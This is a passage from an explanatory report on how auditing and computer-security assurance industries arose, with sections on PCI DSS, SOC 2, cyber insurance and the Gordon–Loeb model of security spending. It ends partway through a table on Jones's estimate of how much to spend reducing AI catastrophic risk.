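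Early British company law left much of the auditing to shareholders. An 1845 Act that governed railways and similar undertakings required auditors to own shares in the company, though they could hire accountants at the company's expense. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which let businesses become companies by registering, also required them to appoint auditors. Each company had to give its auditors full access to its books and present a "full and fair" balance sheet to its shareholders. But the Act did not specify what a balance sheet should contain or require a profit and loss account, and auditors had no established code to follow.

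Parliament dropped the general requirement for an audit in 1856 and did not restore it until 1900. Companies kept hiring auditors in between, and they increasingly chose professional accountants. In 1886 professionals audited 725 (77 per cent) of the 943 companies on British stock exchanges whose auditors historians have identified. This figure leaves out companies with no known auditor, so it does not show how many companies had an audit. Still, the Act of 1900 seems largely to have made compulsory what most companies already did.

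*Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1983) gives the best-known explanation, describing the audit as "part of the efficient technology for organising firms". Investors who expect managers to waste or take some of their money will pay less for shares, which makes it more expensive for the managers to raise capital. An honest manager can therefore gain by hiring an independent person to check the accounts, even if no law requires it.

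Their evidence, which is mostly qualitative, runs from the English merchant guilds of the eleventh century to the American securities laws. It shows that organisations paid for checks long before governments required them. It cannot show that they bought enough checking, or that a guild member reading the accounts did much the same job as a modern auditor. Critics also suspect that some companies wanted business advice and that others hoped to avoid stricter regulation, as Fairbairn openly did when he recruited Manchester's boiler owners. If avoiding regulation was the main motive, the voluntary market depended heavily on the threat of a law.

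### American audits before the law

American companies took up audit later. In 1901 neither the government nor the stock exchanges required audited accounts from industrial corporations, and few disclosed their finances at all. Congress did not act until after the crash of 1929, when it passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required audited accounts from companies selling new securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which by the end of that year required annual audits from companies listed on the stock exchanges.

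By then most of these companies already had auditors. In 1969 the economist George Benston published a count of audited companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, used software to search the surviving annual reports of 1,528 companies, on and off the exchanges. Wiesen (1978), in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, quotes the figure an accountant gave the Senate in 1933.

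| Year | Companies counted | Share with an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Public companies with surviving reports (Bourveau and colleagues) | Under 30 per cent |
| 1926 | 333 on the New York Stock Exchange (Benston) | 82 per cent |
| 1933 | New York Stock Exchange companies (Senate testimony in Wiesen) | 85 per cent |
| 1933 | Public companies with surviving reports (Bourveau and colleagues) | About 80 per cent |
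| 1934 | 508 on the New York Stock Exchange (Benston) | 94 per cent |

The sources agree well enough to settle that audit was common before the federal government required it, but the details are less certain. Benston's two samples differ in size, so the rise from 82 to 94 per cent does not follow one fixed group of companies. Companies on the New York Stock Exchange, the country's leading market, were also not typical of American business. The broader sample leaves out companies that published no report, or whose reports no library kept. Since few industrial companies published anything in 1901, the true share with an audit in 1900 was probably even lower than the table suggests.

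Not every audit in 1933 was entirely voluntary. From April 1932 the Exchange asked companies applying for a listing to promise annual audits. This private compulsion came too late to explain the 82 per cent figure for 1926.

Bourveau and colleagues first estimated what the federal rule added by comparing the years before and after 1934. The average audit rate was 15.6 percentage points higher after 1934, but it had been climbing for decades, and allowing for this trend reduced the increase to between 4.3 and 6 points. They then compared companies subject to the rule with two exempt groups: railways and other transport companies, and companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. These comparisons gave increases of 5.7 and 7.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the companies the rule did affect were large, however, so the increase in audits covered about 10 per cent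 of the whole market by value.

All these figures count audit statements, regardless of what the auditor did before signing them. An auditor in the 1930s could approve a company's accounts without looking at its stock of goods or writing to its customers to confirm what they owed. Many auditors made both checks, but Wiesen reports that the profession still did not require either in 1939. Practice apparently varied a good deal between audit firms. Robert Healy, who had advised Congress on the laws and later became an SEC commissioner, recalled in 1937 that it had been hard even to find a definition of "audit".

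Investors appear to have benefited from better accounts. Barton and Waymire (2004), in *Investor protection under unregulated financial reporting*, studied 540 New York Stock Exchange shares during the crash of October 1929. Shares in companies with higher-quality financial reporting before the crash fell less. They also found that companies reported better when their managers had more to gain from satisfying investors, which fits the theory of Watts and Zimmerman.

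The finding about losses in the crash does not establish that good accounts reduced them, because well-run companies may have both published good accounts and had less to fear from a panic. Leftwich (2004), in a discussion of the paper, accepted the result about managers' incentives but called the one about losses "questionable", given the limits of the theory and the tests. The study also cannot isolate the value of an audit, because it measured the quality of reporting as a whole.

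Evidence on the law itself is mixed. Bourveau and colleagues compared companies that the SEC forced to have audits with companies that already had them. They found no significant difference in how the companies' market value changed, or in how the ease of trading their shares changed. This may mean that forced audits were worth little, or that the rule raised trust in every company, which the comparison would miss. The team thinks the second explanation is less likely because shares outside the regulated exchanges followed similar trends. Binz and Graham, however, found that company earnings became more informative to investors after the 1934 Act, especially where enforcement was stronger.

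In 1964 Congress extended the disclosure rules to larger companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Research published by the Cato Institute found that the shares of newly covered companies gained between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent more than those of similar companies on the exchanges. The 1964 law imposed several kinds of disclosure together, so audit can explain only part of the gain. This result need not conflict with the findings on the 1934 rule, because that rule applied mostly to companies that already had auditors, while the 1964 law reached companies the earlier rule had not covered. The evidence suggests that compulsion matters most where voluntary disclosure has stalled.

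### What compulsion changed

The law gave accountants a market that no longer depended on each client choosing to be audited. They nearly lost that market to the state, because an early version of the 1933 bill would have had government auditors examine companies that issued securities. Colonel Carter, who led the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, argued against this before a Senate committee. When a senator asked who audited the auditors, he replied, "Our conscience." He persuaded the committee to leave the work to private firms.

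Wiesen concludes that the committee knew little about auditing and was not much interested in it. Its chairman hurried Carter along as the discussion reached the purpose of an audit, and senators had to be told twice that most companies on the Exchange were already audited. Congress gave just as little thought to licensing auditors federally. The SEC received power over accounting and auditing standards, but at first left most of the work to the profession.

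Standard rules came at about the same time as the law, although private bodies had begun work on them earlier. The Exchange and the American Institute of Accountants had worked together since the 1920s, and in 1934 the institute published a standard form of audit report. The form replaced "we certify" with "in our opinion", and auditors now stated that the accounts were fairly presented under accepted accounting principles. Bourveau and colleagues found that audit statements became about 50 per cent longer and much more alike. Statements for companies outside the SEC's reach changed too, and it is not clear that auditors spent longer on the work.

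The new wording committed auditors to less, which they had reason to want after the Ultramares case. The audit firm Touche Niven had failed to notice that a client was overstating what its customers owed. A lender, Ultramares, relied on the accounts, lost money and sued. The case established that outsiders could sue an auditor for gross negligence as well as fraud, but not for ordinary carelessness. The 1933 Act went further and let buyers of newly issued securities sue for negligence, so an auditor could owe damages to thousands of people who had never paid it a fee. William O. Douglas, a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote with a colleague that the law now measured an accountant's duty by "his service to investors".

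A few large firms already dominated auditing before the SEC made audits compulsory. In 1927 Price Waterhouse signed 23.2 per cent of the audits in the sample of Bourveau and colleagues, and the ten largest firms together signed about 83 per cent. Over the whole period to 1940 the ten largest signed 68 per cent. Reputation helps explain why size attracted clients. A firm with hundreds of clients risks losing many of them if it gives in to one, so investors have more reason to trust it. Companies tended to choose auditors with many clients, as well as auditors who were nearby and knew their industry. These preferences were, if anything, stronger before the SEC than after it, perhaps because a company that must have an audit has less need to impress anyone with its choice of auditor.

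The SEC began to look more closely at how auditors worked only after 1938, when a fraud came to light at the drug company McKesson & Robbins. The profession continued to regulate itself after that scandal, and Congress did not create a separate regulator for auditors until 2002, after the collapse of Enron.

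## How did computer security become an industry, and what do the histories share?

In 2002, California passed a law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their data. Until then, a company could usually keep a break-in quiet, and it had little reason to pay outsiders to check its defences. Card companies, business customers and insurers soon began to demand evidence of security from the firms they dealt with, mostly through contracts. A large industry grew to supply that evidence. The evidence that its certificates and insurance policies made computers safer is weaker than the evidence for boiler inspection.

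### From worms to breach notices

The first buyers of computer security were protecting their own computers. In the early 1970s the US military assigned teams to break into its own shared computers. This practice became penetration testing, in which experts attack a system with the owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find. Viruses for IBM personal computers appeared in 1986, and within a few years several companies were selling programs to detect and remove them. Customers bought these programs voluntarily because viruses damaged their own machines.

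On 2 November 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It slowed or stopped perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon University to run an emergency response team. The team collected reports of attacks and sent out warnings and fixes, but it had no power to inspect anyone's computers. Other governments and large companies later set up similar teams.

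Stolen customer records were a harder problem, because most of the harm fell on the customers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, describe how the law changed this. In 2002 thieves took information about thousands of California's state employees from a government data centre. The state then passed SB 1386, the first American law to make companies report breaches of personal information. It took effect in July 2003. People who learned that a company had lost their data could sue it, and many did. In 2015 the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, put the average legal costs of a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims.

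SB 1386 worked much like Britain's Boiler Explosions Act of 1882. Both laws required owners to report accidents, left prevention up to the owners, and helped private firms find customers. By 2018 every American state had a breach-notification law.

### The card companies' rules

Card companies could impose security rules without waiting for a legislature. A shop that takes cards has a contract with a bank (its acquiring bank), which has contracts with the card companies. In December 2004 the card companies used these contracts to apply a single set of rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), to every business that handles card numbers. The rules cover matters such as firewalls, encryption and who may see the data. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire. Many must also pay an approved firm to scan their websites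 for weaknesses every three months.

When thieves stole card numbers from a shop, banks often had to refund the cardholders and issue new cards. The standard made shops pay to prevent these thefts.

Enforcement of PCI DSS has been weak. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite industry estimates of penalties between $5,000 and $100,000 a month, because the card companies' council publishes no official scale. A ban on taking cards would hurt a merchant far more, but the acquiring bank would have to impose it on its own customer and might lose the business. A merchant that breaks the rules can often carry on and pay a modest fine.

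Surveys by the telecoms company Verizon found that 43.4 per cent of organisations complied fully with the standard in 2020, 32.4 per cent in 2022 and 14.3 per cent in 2023. The last fall may be temporary, because companies were preparing for a new version of the standard. A company that missed a single requirement counted as not fully compliant, so these figures do not mean that most merchants ignored the rules.

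Park and Hastings's comparison cannot support their claim that tougher sanctions produce better compliance. They credit the American health privacy law, HIPAA, with 92 per cent compliance because regulators fined very few organisations. By that method, a law under which nobody was ever fined would have 100 per cent compliance. Their figure of 70 per cent for NIS2, a European security directive, is a projection of how many member states would write it into national law by the end of 2025, and does not measure how many companies obey it.

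### Certificates as a condition of sale

Business customers put similar pressure on their suppliers. A bank that keeps records with a software company is harmed too if those records leak, but it can't inspect every supplier itself. Many customers began asking suppliers for one of two documents.

The first is a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard published in 2005. *Human Behaviour as an aspect of Cyber Security Assurance* (2016) traces the standard to a British one, BS 7799-2. The certificate covers how an organisation manages its risks, not its products, as does certification to the newer AI standard ISO/IEC 42001.

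The other is SOC 2, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced in about 2011. It is an accountant's report on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, related matters such as privacy. The company describes its own controls, for example a rule that managers cancel a departing employee's access within a day. For a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. To test the rule about departing employees, the accountant might choose 25 former employees and check when each lost access.

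No general law requires either document, so suppliers pay for them to win sales. Danish software suppliers interviewed for *No Silver Bullet* (2025) said that some clients would negotiate over certificates or accept other evidence. One supplier had passed an ISO 27001 compliance check without going on to certification, and several gave clients the results of penetration tests.

Other firms make money by helping suppliers to prepare. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*, reports that the compliance company Scytale drove an LED truck around New York during Tech Week to warn start-ups that they were losing sales because they lacked a SOC 2 report. Scytale has an interest in saying so, but start-ups do pay for this kind of help. Its competitor Vanta had $300 million in annual recurring revenue by April 2026, according to Fortune.

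These firms are a small part of the security industry. In September 2026, the research company Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on information security would reach $247.5 billion that year, according to the Software Strategies Blog. The total covers security software, outside services and network equipment, with no separate line for the wages of organisations' own security staff. Gartner (2025) had earlier split its $213 billion forecast for 2025 into $106 billion for software, $84 billion for services and $23 billion for network equipment. Most of the money therefore buys protection. Independent checks are included in services, but the published totals do not list them separately. Securing AI systems is a small but fast-growing market, which Gartner (2026) expects to reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027. Economists often use the Gordon–Loeb model to study whether companies spend the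 right amount on security, which these totals do not show.

### Cyber insurance

Insurers made boiler inspection popular and paid for the first electrical laboratory, but in computer security they mostly came in after companies were already being sued. A few sold policies for internet risks in the late 1990s, and the business grew once breach-notification laws gave companies legal costs to insure against. Policies now cover breaches of personal data, attacks that knock a website offline, ransomware and investigations by regulators. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that the share of one large broker's clients buying cyber cover had risen from 26 per cent in 2016 to 47 per cent in 2020.

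The American government hoped this market would do for computers what fire insurance had done for buildings. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand it. As Schwarcz and Wolff describe the plan, insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and offer discounts to customers who took them. Because policies were renewed each year, insurers could also update their requirements faster than a regulator could.

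Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money to release them, showed how little the insurers knew. Claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. The credit rating agency Fitch Ratings calculated that claims and related legal costs took 73 per cent of the premiums on stand-alone American cyber policies in 2020, up from an average of 42 per cent over the previous five years. Insurers raised prices steeply and became stricter about whom they would cover. Many began to require multi-factor authentication, which uses a second proof of identity besides a password, and endpoint detection, software that watches each computer for signs of an attack.

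Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance has helped companies pay for incidents but has done little to prevent them. They give three main reasons. First, insurers lacked good data, because victims did not report most attacks and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. Second, insurers relied on questionnaires, which can show that a company uses encryption but not whether the encryption is set up properly. Most insurers then based the premium on the company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. Third, a flaw in a product such as Windows could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding some catastrophes, such as attacks by foreign states.

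Underwriters, actuaries and claims specialists acknowledged the data problem in a focus group for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020). They described gaps at several stages of data collection and discussed building a dataset that competing insurers could share. In 2022, Congress passed a law to collect data through the government, providing for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to a federal agency.

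Insurance could even make it harder to learn from an attack. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, otherwise defends insurers but acknowledges that some provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder. A written account of what went wrong might have helped someone sue.

Trout defends insurers by arguing that they have improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, often with help from cloud providers, and they broadly agree on which controls to require. Trout also argues that even a crude premium, one that rises with the size of a business but ignores how careful it is, discourages some risky activity. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the research predates that job.

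The best figures on whether the controls work come from brokers. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compared insurance claims by the broker's clients with their answers to a security questionnaire. Cybersecurity Dive reports that companies that automated hardening, which means applying secure settings to servers and other systems, were about six times less likely to suffer a breach. Multi-factor authentication made a company 1.4 times less likely to suffer damage from an attack, and it worked only if the company used it for every route to its critical data.

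The broker's later study, summarised in Marsh McLennan's *Incident Response Planning Emerges as a Key Cybersecurity Control* (2025), found that the likelihood of a breach was 10 per cent lower for each additional 25 per cent of a company's computers that had endpoint detection. If those reductions compound, a company with endpoint detection on all its computers would be about a third less likely to suffer a breach than one with it on none.

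These are correlations, and they have the same weakness as the boiler insurers' records. A company that hardens every server is probably careful in other ways too. The companies also assessed themselves, and Marsh McLennan sells insurance and security advice. Even if the controls prevent breaches, the data do not show that companies adopted them because insurers insisted. To measure that, a researcher would need to compare similar companies with and without the requirement, or track the same companies before and after insurers introduced it.

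The finding on multi-factor authentication supports part of Schwarcz and Wolff's case, since a questionnaire is a poor way to find a single old account that lacks it. Their evidence about prices does not settle whether insurers can reduce risk by making precautions a condition of cover, which is largely how the factory mutuals got sprinklers into mills. Cyber insurers have probably raised the minimum level of security among their customers since 2020, but nobody has shown by how much.

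### Do certificates track security?

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) tested certification directly, by submitting a site that should have failed. The researchers built an online shop with 35 security flaws that they could switch on or off, and paid six services to scan it. None of the six fully followed the card industry's scanning guidelines, and some passed the shop while it still had serious flaws. The researchers then ran their own simple scanner on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one fault that should have made them fail. Many of those faults may never have led to a theft, so this is evidence of poor checking more than of actual losses.

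Good controls could still prevent many attacks if companies applied them properly. Cyber Essentials is a British certification scheme based on a short list of technical controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) reconstructed nine ransomware attacks and found that in six of them, these controls alone could have blocked every route the attackers might have used. The analysis was theoretical and assumed that the controls were in place and working, which is what a certificate is supposed to establish.

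Audits required by law provide some information about security. After Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made many listed companies obtain an auditor's opinion on their internal financial controls. Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, estimated that an unfavourable opinion was associated with about 8.5 per cent more breaches. That is a small difference given how expensive the audits are, although their main purpose is to protect the accounts. All the companies in the study that had lost credit card data had received unfavourable opinions, but an auditor may criticise a company's controls because of a breach that has already happened.

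In March 2026 a dispute broke out over whether some SOC 2 reports involved any real checking. An anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused Delve, a start-up that sells automated compliance, of fabricating evidence for its clients. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company wrote auditors' conclusions, which audit firms merely signed, and told clients they complied fully when they had skipped major requirements. The writer was a former client, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The founders denied the allegations and called them a "coordinated smear campaign". The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients said they were moving to competitors, and that Delve blamed the similarities between its reports on standard templates.

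Both outlets treat the charges as allegations, and neither confirms that Delve invented evidence. But the accountants' institute, the AICPA, was worried about SOC 2 audits more broadly. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the risk that audits of different clients will have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. An AICPA official said some firms were "leaning too heavily" on outside software platforms.

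Accounting firms in the AICPA's peer review programme have other accountants check their work every three years. In May 2026 the AICPA warned these reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file was often not enough. If they suspect a problem, they may now compare about five audits led by different partners. A customer who reads only its own supplier's report cannot tell that a hundred other companies received the same one.

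### The four histories compared

The table below lists the main steps in each industry. Its last two rows count the years from the first private checks. The dates for computer security are the least certain. Counting from the military's break-in teams of the 1970s instead would add about twenty years to both computer security figures.

| | Boilers (Britain) | Electrical goods (US) | Company accounts (US) | Computer security |
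|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visible losses | Explosions, common by the 1840s | Fires from early wiring, 1880s | No clear first date; heavy losses in the crash of 1929 | Viruses from 1986, the Morris worm in 1988 |
| First private checks | Manchester association, 1855 | Merrill's laboratory, 1894 | Voluntary audits, before 1900 | Commercial penetration tests, by the mid-1990s |
| Who forced payment | Nobody directly; owners feared a law, and insurers sold inspection cheaply | Fire insurers and city inspectors | Investors, then the New York Stock Exchange from 1932 | Card companies from 2004, then business customers and insurers |
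| Common standard | None agreed by 1900 | National Electrical Code, 1897 | Standard audit report, 1934 | PCI DSS, 2004; ISO/IEC 27001, 2005; SOC 2, about 2011 |
| Legal mandate | Safety rules for factory boilers, 1902 | City by city, before 1914 | Federal laws of 1933 and 1934 | By sector: US health data from 2005, EU essential services under a 2016 directive |
| Years from checks to standard | More than 45 | 3 | At least 34 | About 10 |
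| Years from checks to mandate | 47 | Under 20 | At least 33 | About 10 to 20 |

In each case, private checks came before a general legal requirement, and somebody with power over the seller or owner helped spread them. The law also mattered before it required checks. Fairbairn recruited boiler owners who feared government inspection, and breach-notification laws created legal costs that companies wanted to insure against.

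Other countries did not follow this order. France regulated boilers decades before boiler owners there formed inspection associations, and Britain required company audits early, then dropped the rule for more than forty years. The time from first checks to a common standard ranges from three years to more than 45, so the table can't be used to predict how long that step will take.

Computer security differs from the other three because it has to deal with attackers. Unlike corrosion, they adapt when inspectors learn to find them, so last year's insurance claims are a poor guide to next year's. Electrical goods had one code and one dominant laboratory, while a software company may need PCI DSS, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 to satisfy different customers. Insurers also had a much smaller part in starting the computer security industry. The card companies took the lead because they could make their security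 requirements a condition of accepting cards.

All four industries survived and grew, which biases any comparison between them. Suppose twenty new technologies caused well-publicised accidents and only four gave rise to a lasting trust industry. A historian who studied only those four would find accidents at the start of every story, even though accidents led to a lasting industry in only one case in five. Explaining why some technologies give rise to such an industry also requires studying the ones that don't.

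In boiler inspection, the Manchester association stalled while it refused to pay claims, but Longridge's company grew quickly in the same market by selling much the same inspections at a lower price and with insurance.

Computer security offers a clearer example of failure. In the 1980s the US Defense Department began grading commercial operating systems against published security criteria known as the Orange Book. The government provided the standard and the expert evaluators, and was itself a large customer. But an evaluation could take years, and by then the maker was often selling a newer, ungraded version. Few commercial buyers asked for the ratings, and the government replaced the scheme around the end of the 1990s.

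## When does it pay to prevent a failure rather than bear its cost?

The companies that ignored the Orange Book ratings may have been right. Prevention costs money, and some failures are rare or cheap enough to put up with. Economists have worked out how much a company should spend on prevention when it bears the whole loss. By the same reasoning, it will spend too little, and perhaps nothing, when others bear most of the loss.

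### Three ways to deal with a loss

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways of dealing with a possible loss. *Self-protection* makes the loss less likely, as the factory mutuals' safer lanterns did. *Self-insurance* makes the loss smaller, as sprinklers do once a fire has started. (Businesses now use this term for setting money aside instead of buying a policy.) *Market insurance* leaves the likelihood and size of the loss unchanged, but an insurer pays for it. The boiler owners who paid 17 shillings for inspection and 3 for insurance were mostly buying self-protection.

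According to Loubergé and Dionne (2024), in *Developments in Risk and Insurance Economics*, Ehrlich and Becker found that people without insurance will spend money on both kinds of prevention, but usually not enough to remove the risk completely, because the last part costs too much to remove. Ehrlich and Becker also found that self-insurance and market insurance are substitutes. Both reduce a mill owner's losses from a fire, so an owner with good cover has less reason to install sprinklers. The factory mutuals avoided this problem by making sprinklers a condition of cover.

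Insurance can encourage self-protection if premiums fall when policyholders take more care. But an insurer that cannot see how careful they are cannot adjust their premiums accordingly. Healthcare Economist quotes Ehrlich and Becker's conclusion that self-protection would then "usually be discouraged by market insurance", a problem known as moral hazard.

### How much to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect its data. Their model also fits many other preventable losses. A company could lose an amount *L*, and *S*(*z*) is the probability of that loss after the company has spent *z* on security. It should choose the *z* that makes this total as small as possible:

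*S*(*z*)*L* + *z*

The first term is the expected loss that remains, and the second is the cost of prevention. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore keep spending until one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar.

Suppose a failure would cost $10 million and has a probability of 0.4, so the expected loss is $4 million. Spending *z* million dollars on prevention cuts the probability to 0.4/(*z* + 1).

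| Spending | Probability of loss | Expected loss | Total expected cost | Average saving per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.40 | $4.00m | $4.00m | – |
| $0.5m | 0.27 | $2.67m | $3.17m | $2.67 |
| $1m | 0.20 | $2.00m | $3.00m | $2.00 |
| $2m | 0.13 | $1.33m | $3.33m | $1.33 |
| $3m | 0.10 | $1.00m | $4.00m | $1.00 |

The company should spend $1 million, which lowers its total expected cost from $4 million to $3 million. A second million would reduce expected losses by only $0.67 million.

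In this example the best amount is 25 per cent of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that it always stays below 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, for two families of functions:

*S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1)

Here *v* is the probability of a loss without extra spending, and α and β measure how well the spending works. The example belongs to the first family, with α and β both equal to 1. When β is 1, the best amount to spend is never more than 25 per cent of the expected loss.

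In the second family, some things are too exposed to be worth protecting. With a potential loss of $400,000 and α at 0.00001, spending pays only if the initial probability of a loss is between about 10 and 70 per cent. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its businesses. If the news can leak from many places, even limited efforts to keep it secret may cost more than they save.

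The 37 per cent limit holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. The probability can be written as *S* = *v*e^(−*g*), where *g* starts at zero and grows with spending, *z*. The condition means that *g* grows at a constant or falling rate, so *g* is at least *z* times its current rate of growth, *g*′. At the best level of spending, the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so *g*′*SL* = 1. Therefore *z* ≤ *gSL* = *vL* × *g*e^(−*g*). Since *g*e^(−*g*) is never more than 1/*e*, the best level of spending is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the original expected loss *vL*.

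The limit does not hold for some other functions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considers threats that a company can remove completely if it spends enough. The best amount to spend can then approach 50 per cent of the expected loss, or nearly 100 per cent if one technical condition is relaxed. In a case near 100 per cent, if each dollar cut the $4 million expected loss by $1.05 until $3.8 million had removed it, the company should spend the whole $3.8 million. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov have extended the 37 per cent result to many functions, and the counterexamples fall outside Lelarge's assumptions.

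The 37 per cent figure is a rule of thumb at best. Willemson points out that there is no reason to think either of the original families describes a real threat. The proof also assumes that new security measures have no fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities, and they deliberately leave out catastrophic losses. The company in their model considers only averages, whereas a company facing ruin would pay extra to avoid it.

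### When other people bear the loss

If the company in the example would bear only $2.5 million of the $10 million loss, its own expected loss is $1 million, and spending $*z* million on prevention lowers that to $1/(*z* + 1) million. The first dollar spent saves the company no more than a dollar, and later dollars save less, so the company spends nothing. The expected loss to everyone remains $4 million, although $1 million of prevention would have halved it.

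A company might bear so little of the loss for two common reasons. The harm may fall on outsiders who cannot claim compensation, which economists call an externality. Or the company may be what lawyers call judgment-proof: it owns only $2.5 million, so it cannot pay more than that, whatever a court orders. A law that makes companies liable for all the harm they cause can solve the first problem but does little about the second.

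Compulsory insurance can deal with both if the policy covers the whole loss. Suppose an insurer charges exactly the expected loss, 4/(*z* + 1) million dollars. The company's total cost is then *z* + 4/(*z* + 1), the same as if it bore the whole loss itself. It therefore spends $1 million on prevention and pays a premium of $2 million.

This works only if the insurer can observe *z*. If it can't, the company pays the same premium however careful it is, so it saves money by spending nothing on prevention. An insurer that expects this will charge the full $4 million. Cyber insurers that set premiums by revenue and industry were close to this.

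The company would not buy full cover voluntarily, because its expected cost is $1 million without insurance and $3 million with it. Some companies could not afford the extra $2 million and would close. Closure is good if the business is worth less than the harm it causes, but bad if it has large benefits for people who do not pay for them.

### Prevention, checking and failure

Factory managers weigh the same choice using cost-of-quality accounting, which the American engineer Armand Feigenbaum set out in the 1950s. It divides costs into three groups. Prevention costs include training, better machines and design reviews. Appraisal costs include inspections and tests. Failure costs include scrap and repairs when the factory finds the fault, and refunds, recalls and lawsuits when the customer does.

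Checking pays mainly because a fault usually costs much less to deal with before the product leaves the factory. Suppose a factory makes switches in batches of 1,000, and 20 in each batch are faulty. A faulty switch costs $500 if a customer finds it and $10 if the factory does. A test that catches every fault costs $3 a switch. A better machine would cost $1,000 a batch and reduce the number of faulty switches to five per batch.

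| Choice | Prevention | Checking | Failure | Total per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Test every switch | $0 | $3,000 | $200 | $3,200 |
| Use the better machine | $1,000 | $0 | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| Do both | $1,000 | $3,000 | $50 | $4,050 |

Either measure is well worth its cost on its own, but doing both is worse than doing one. A study of the machine alone would show that it saved $7,500 for $1,000, but a factory that already tested its switches would lose money by buying it.

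The factory's accounts include only the costs it pays. If each faulty switch that reaches a customer costs the factory $50 and the customer $450, doing nothing costs the factory $1,000, which is less than any of the alternatives, so the test and the better machine would both look like a waste of money in its accounts.

The money spent on an AI evaluation is a checking cost. The evaluation reduces harm only if somebody responds to a bad result, for example by fixing the model, restricting its use or delaying its release. A developer that would release the model whatever the result has little reason to pay for the test, except to reassure other people.

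### Measured returns

The best-known estimates of what prevention saves come from natural disasters. The first edition of *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves*, published in 2005 by the National Institute of Building Sciences, an American non-profit, found that each dollar of federal grants to reduce disaster damage saved about $4. The return was about $5 for flood projects and $1.50 for earthquake projects. The 2019 edition put the savings at $6 for each dollar of federal grants and $11 for each dollar spent on meeting modern building codes.

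These figures come mostly from models. Engineers estimated how often floods, storms and earthquakes would happen and how much damage they would do to buildings with and without the work. They added the value of avoiding deaths, injuries and lost business, then converted future savings into today's money.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared spending on disaster preparedness in American counties with records of the damage that followed. It estimated that a dollar of preparedness was worth about $15 in avoided damage. It also found that voters rewarded politicians for disaster relief but not for preparedness, which helps explain why governments might pass up such a good investment.

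These ratios are averages, so they can show savings greater than spending even after extra spending has stopped paying for itself. In the $10 million example, spending $2 million saves an average of $1.33 per dollar, even though the second million loses money. The company with the highest ratio in that table spends only $0.5 million, which is too little.

Selection can also raise the ratio. Federal agencies generally fund mitigation projects that have passed a cost-benefit test, so the next project may have a lower ratio than the average funded one. Comparisons between places have the same weakness as the boiler insurers' records, because a county that prepares for floods may also be careful in other ways.

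The models' results depend on assumptions about the distant future. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, avoiding $100 of damage in 50 years is worth $37 today, but at 7 per cent it is worth only $3.40. The results may also depend on the assumption that people will maintain a flood barrier for decades. Many published returns on prevention come from those who sell it or run the programme, and a supplier has little reason to publish a low return. Some studies, however, understate the return because they leave out benefits that are hard to value.

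### A price for catastrophic AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, had to start from assumptions because AI catastrophes, unlike floods, have no historical record. In his main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure US government agencies use, and gives no weight to future generations.

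On these assumptions, Jones calculates that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP each year for ten years. This would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
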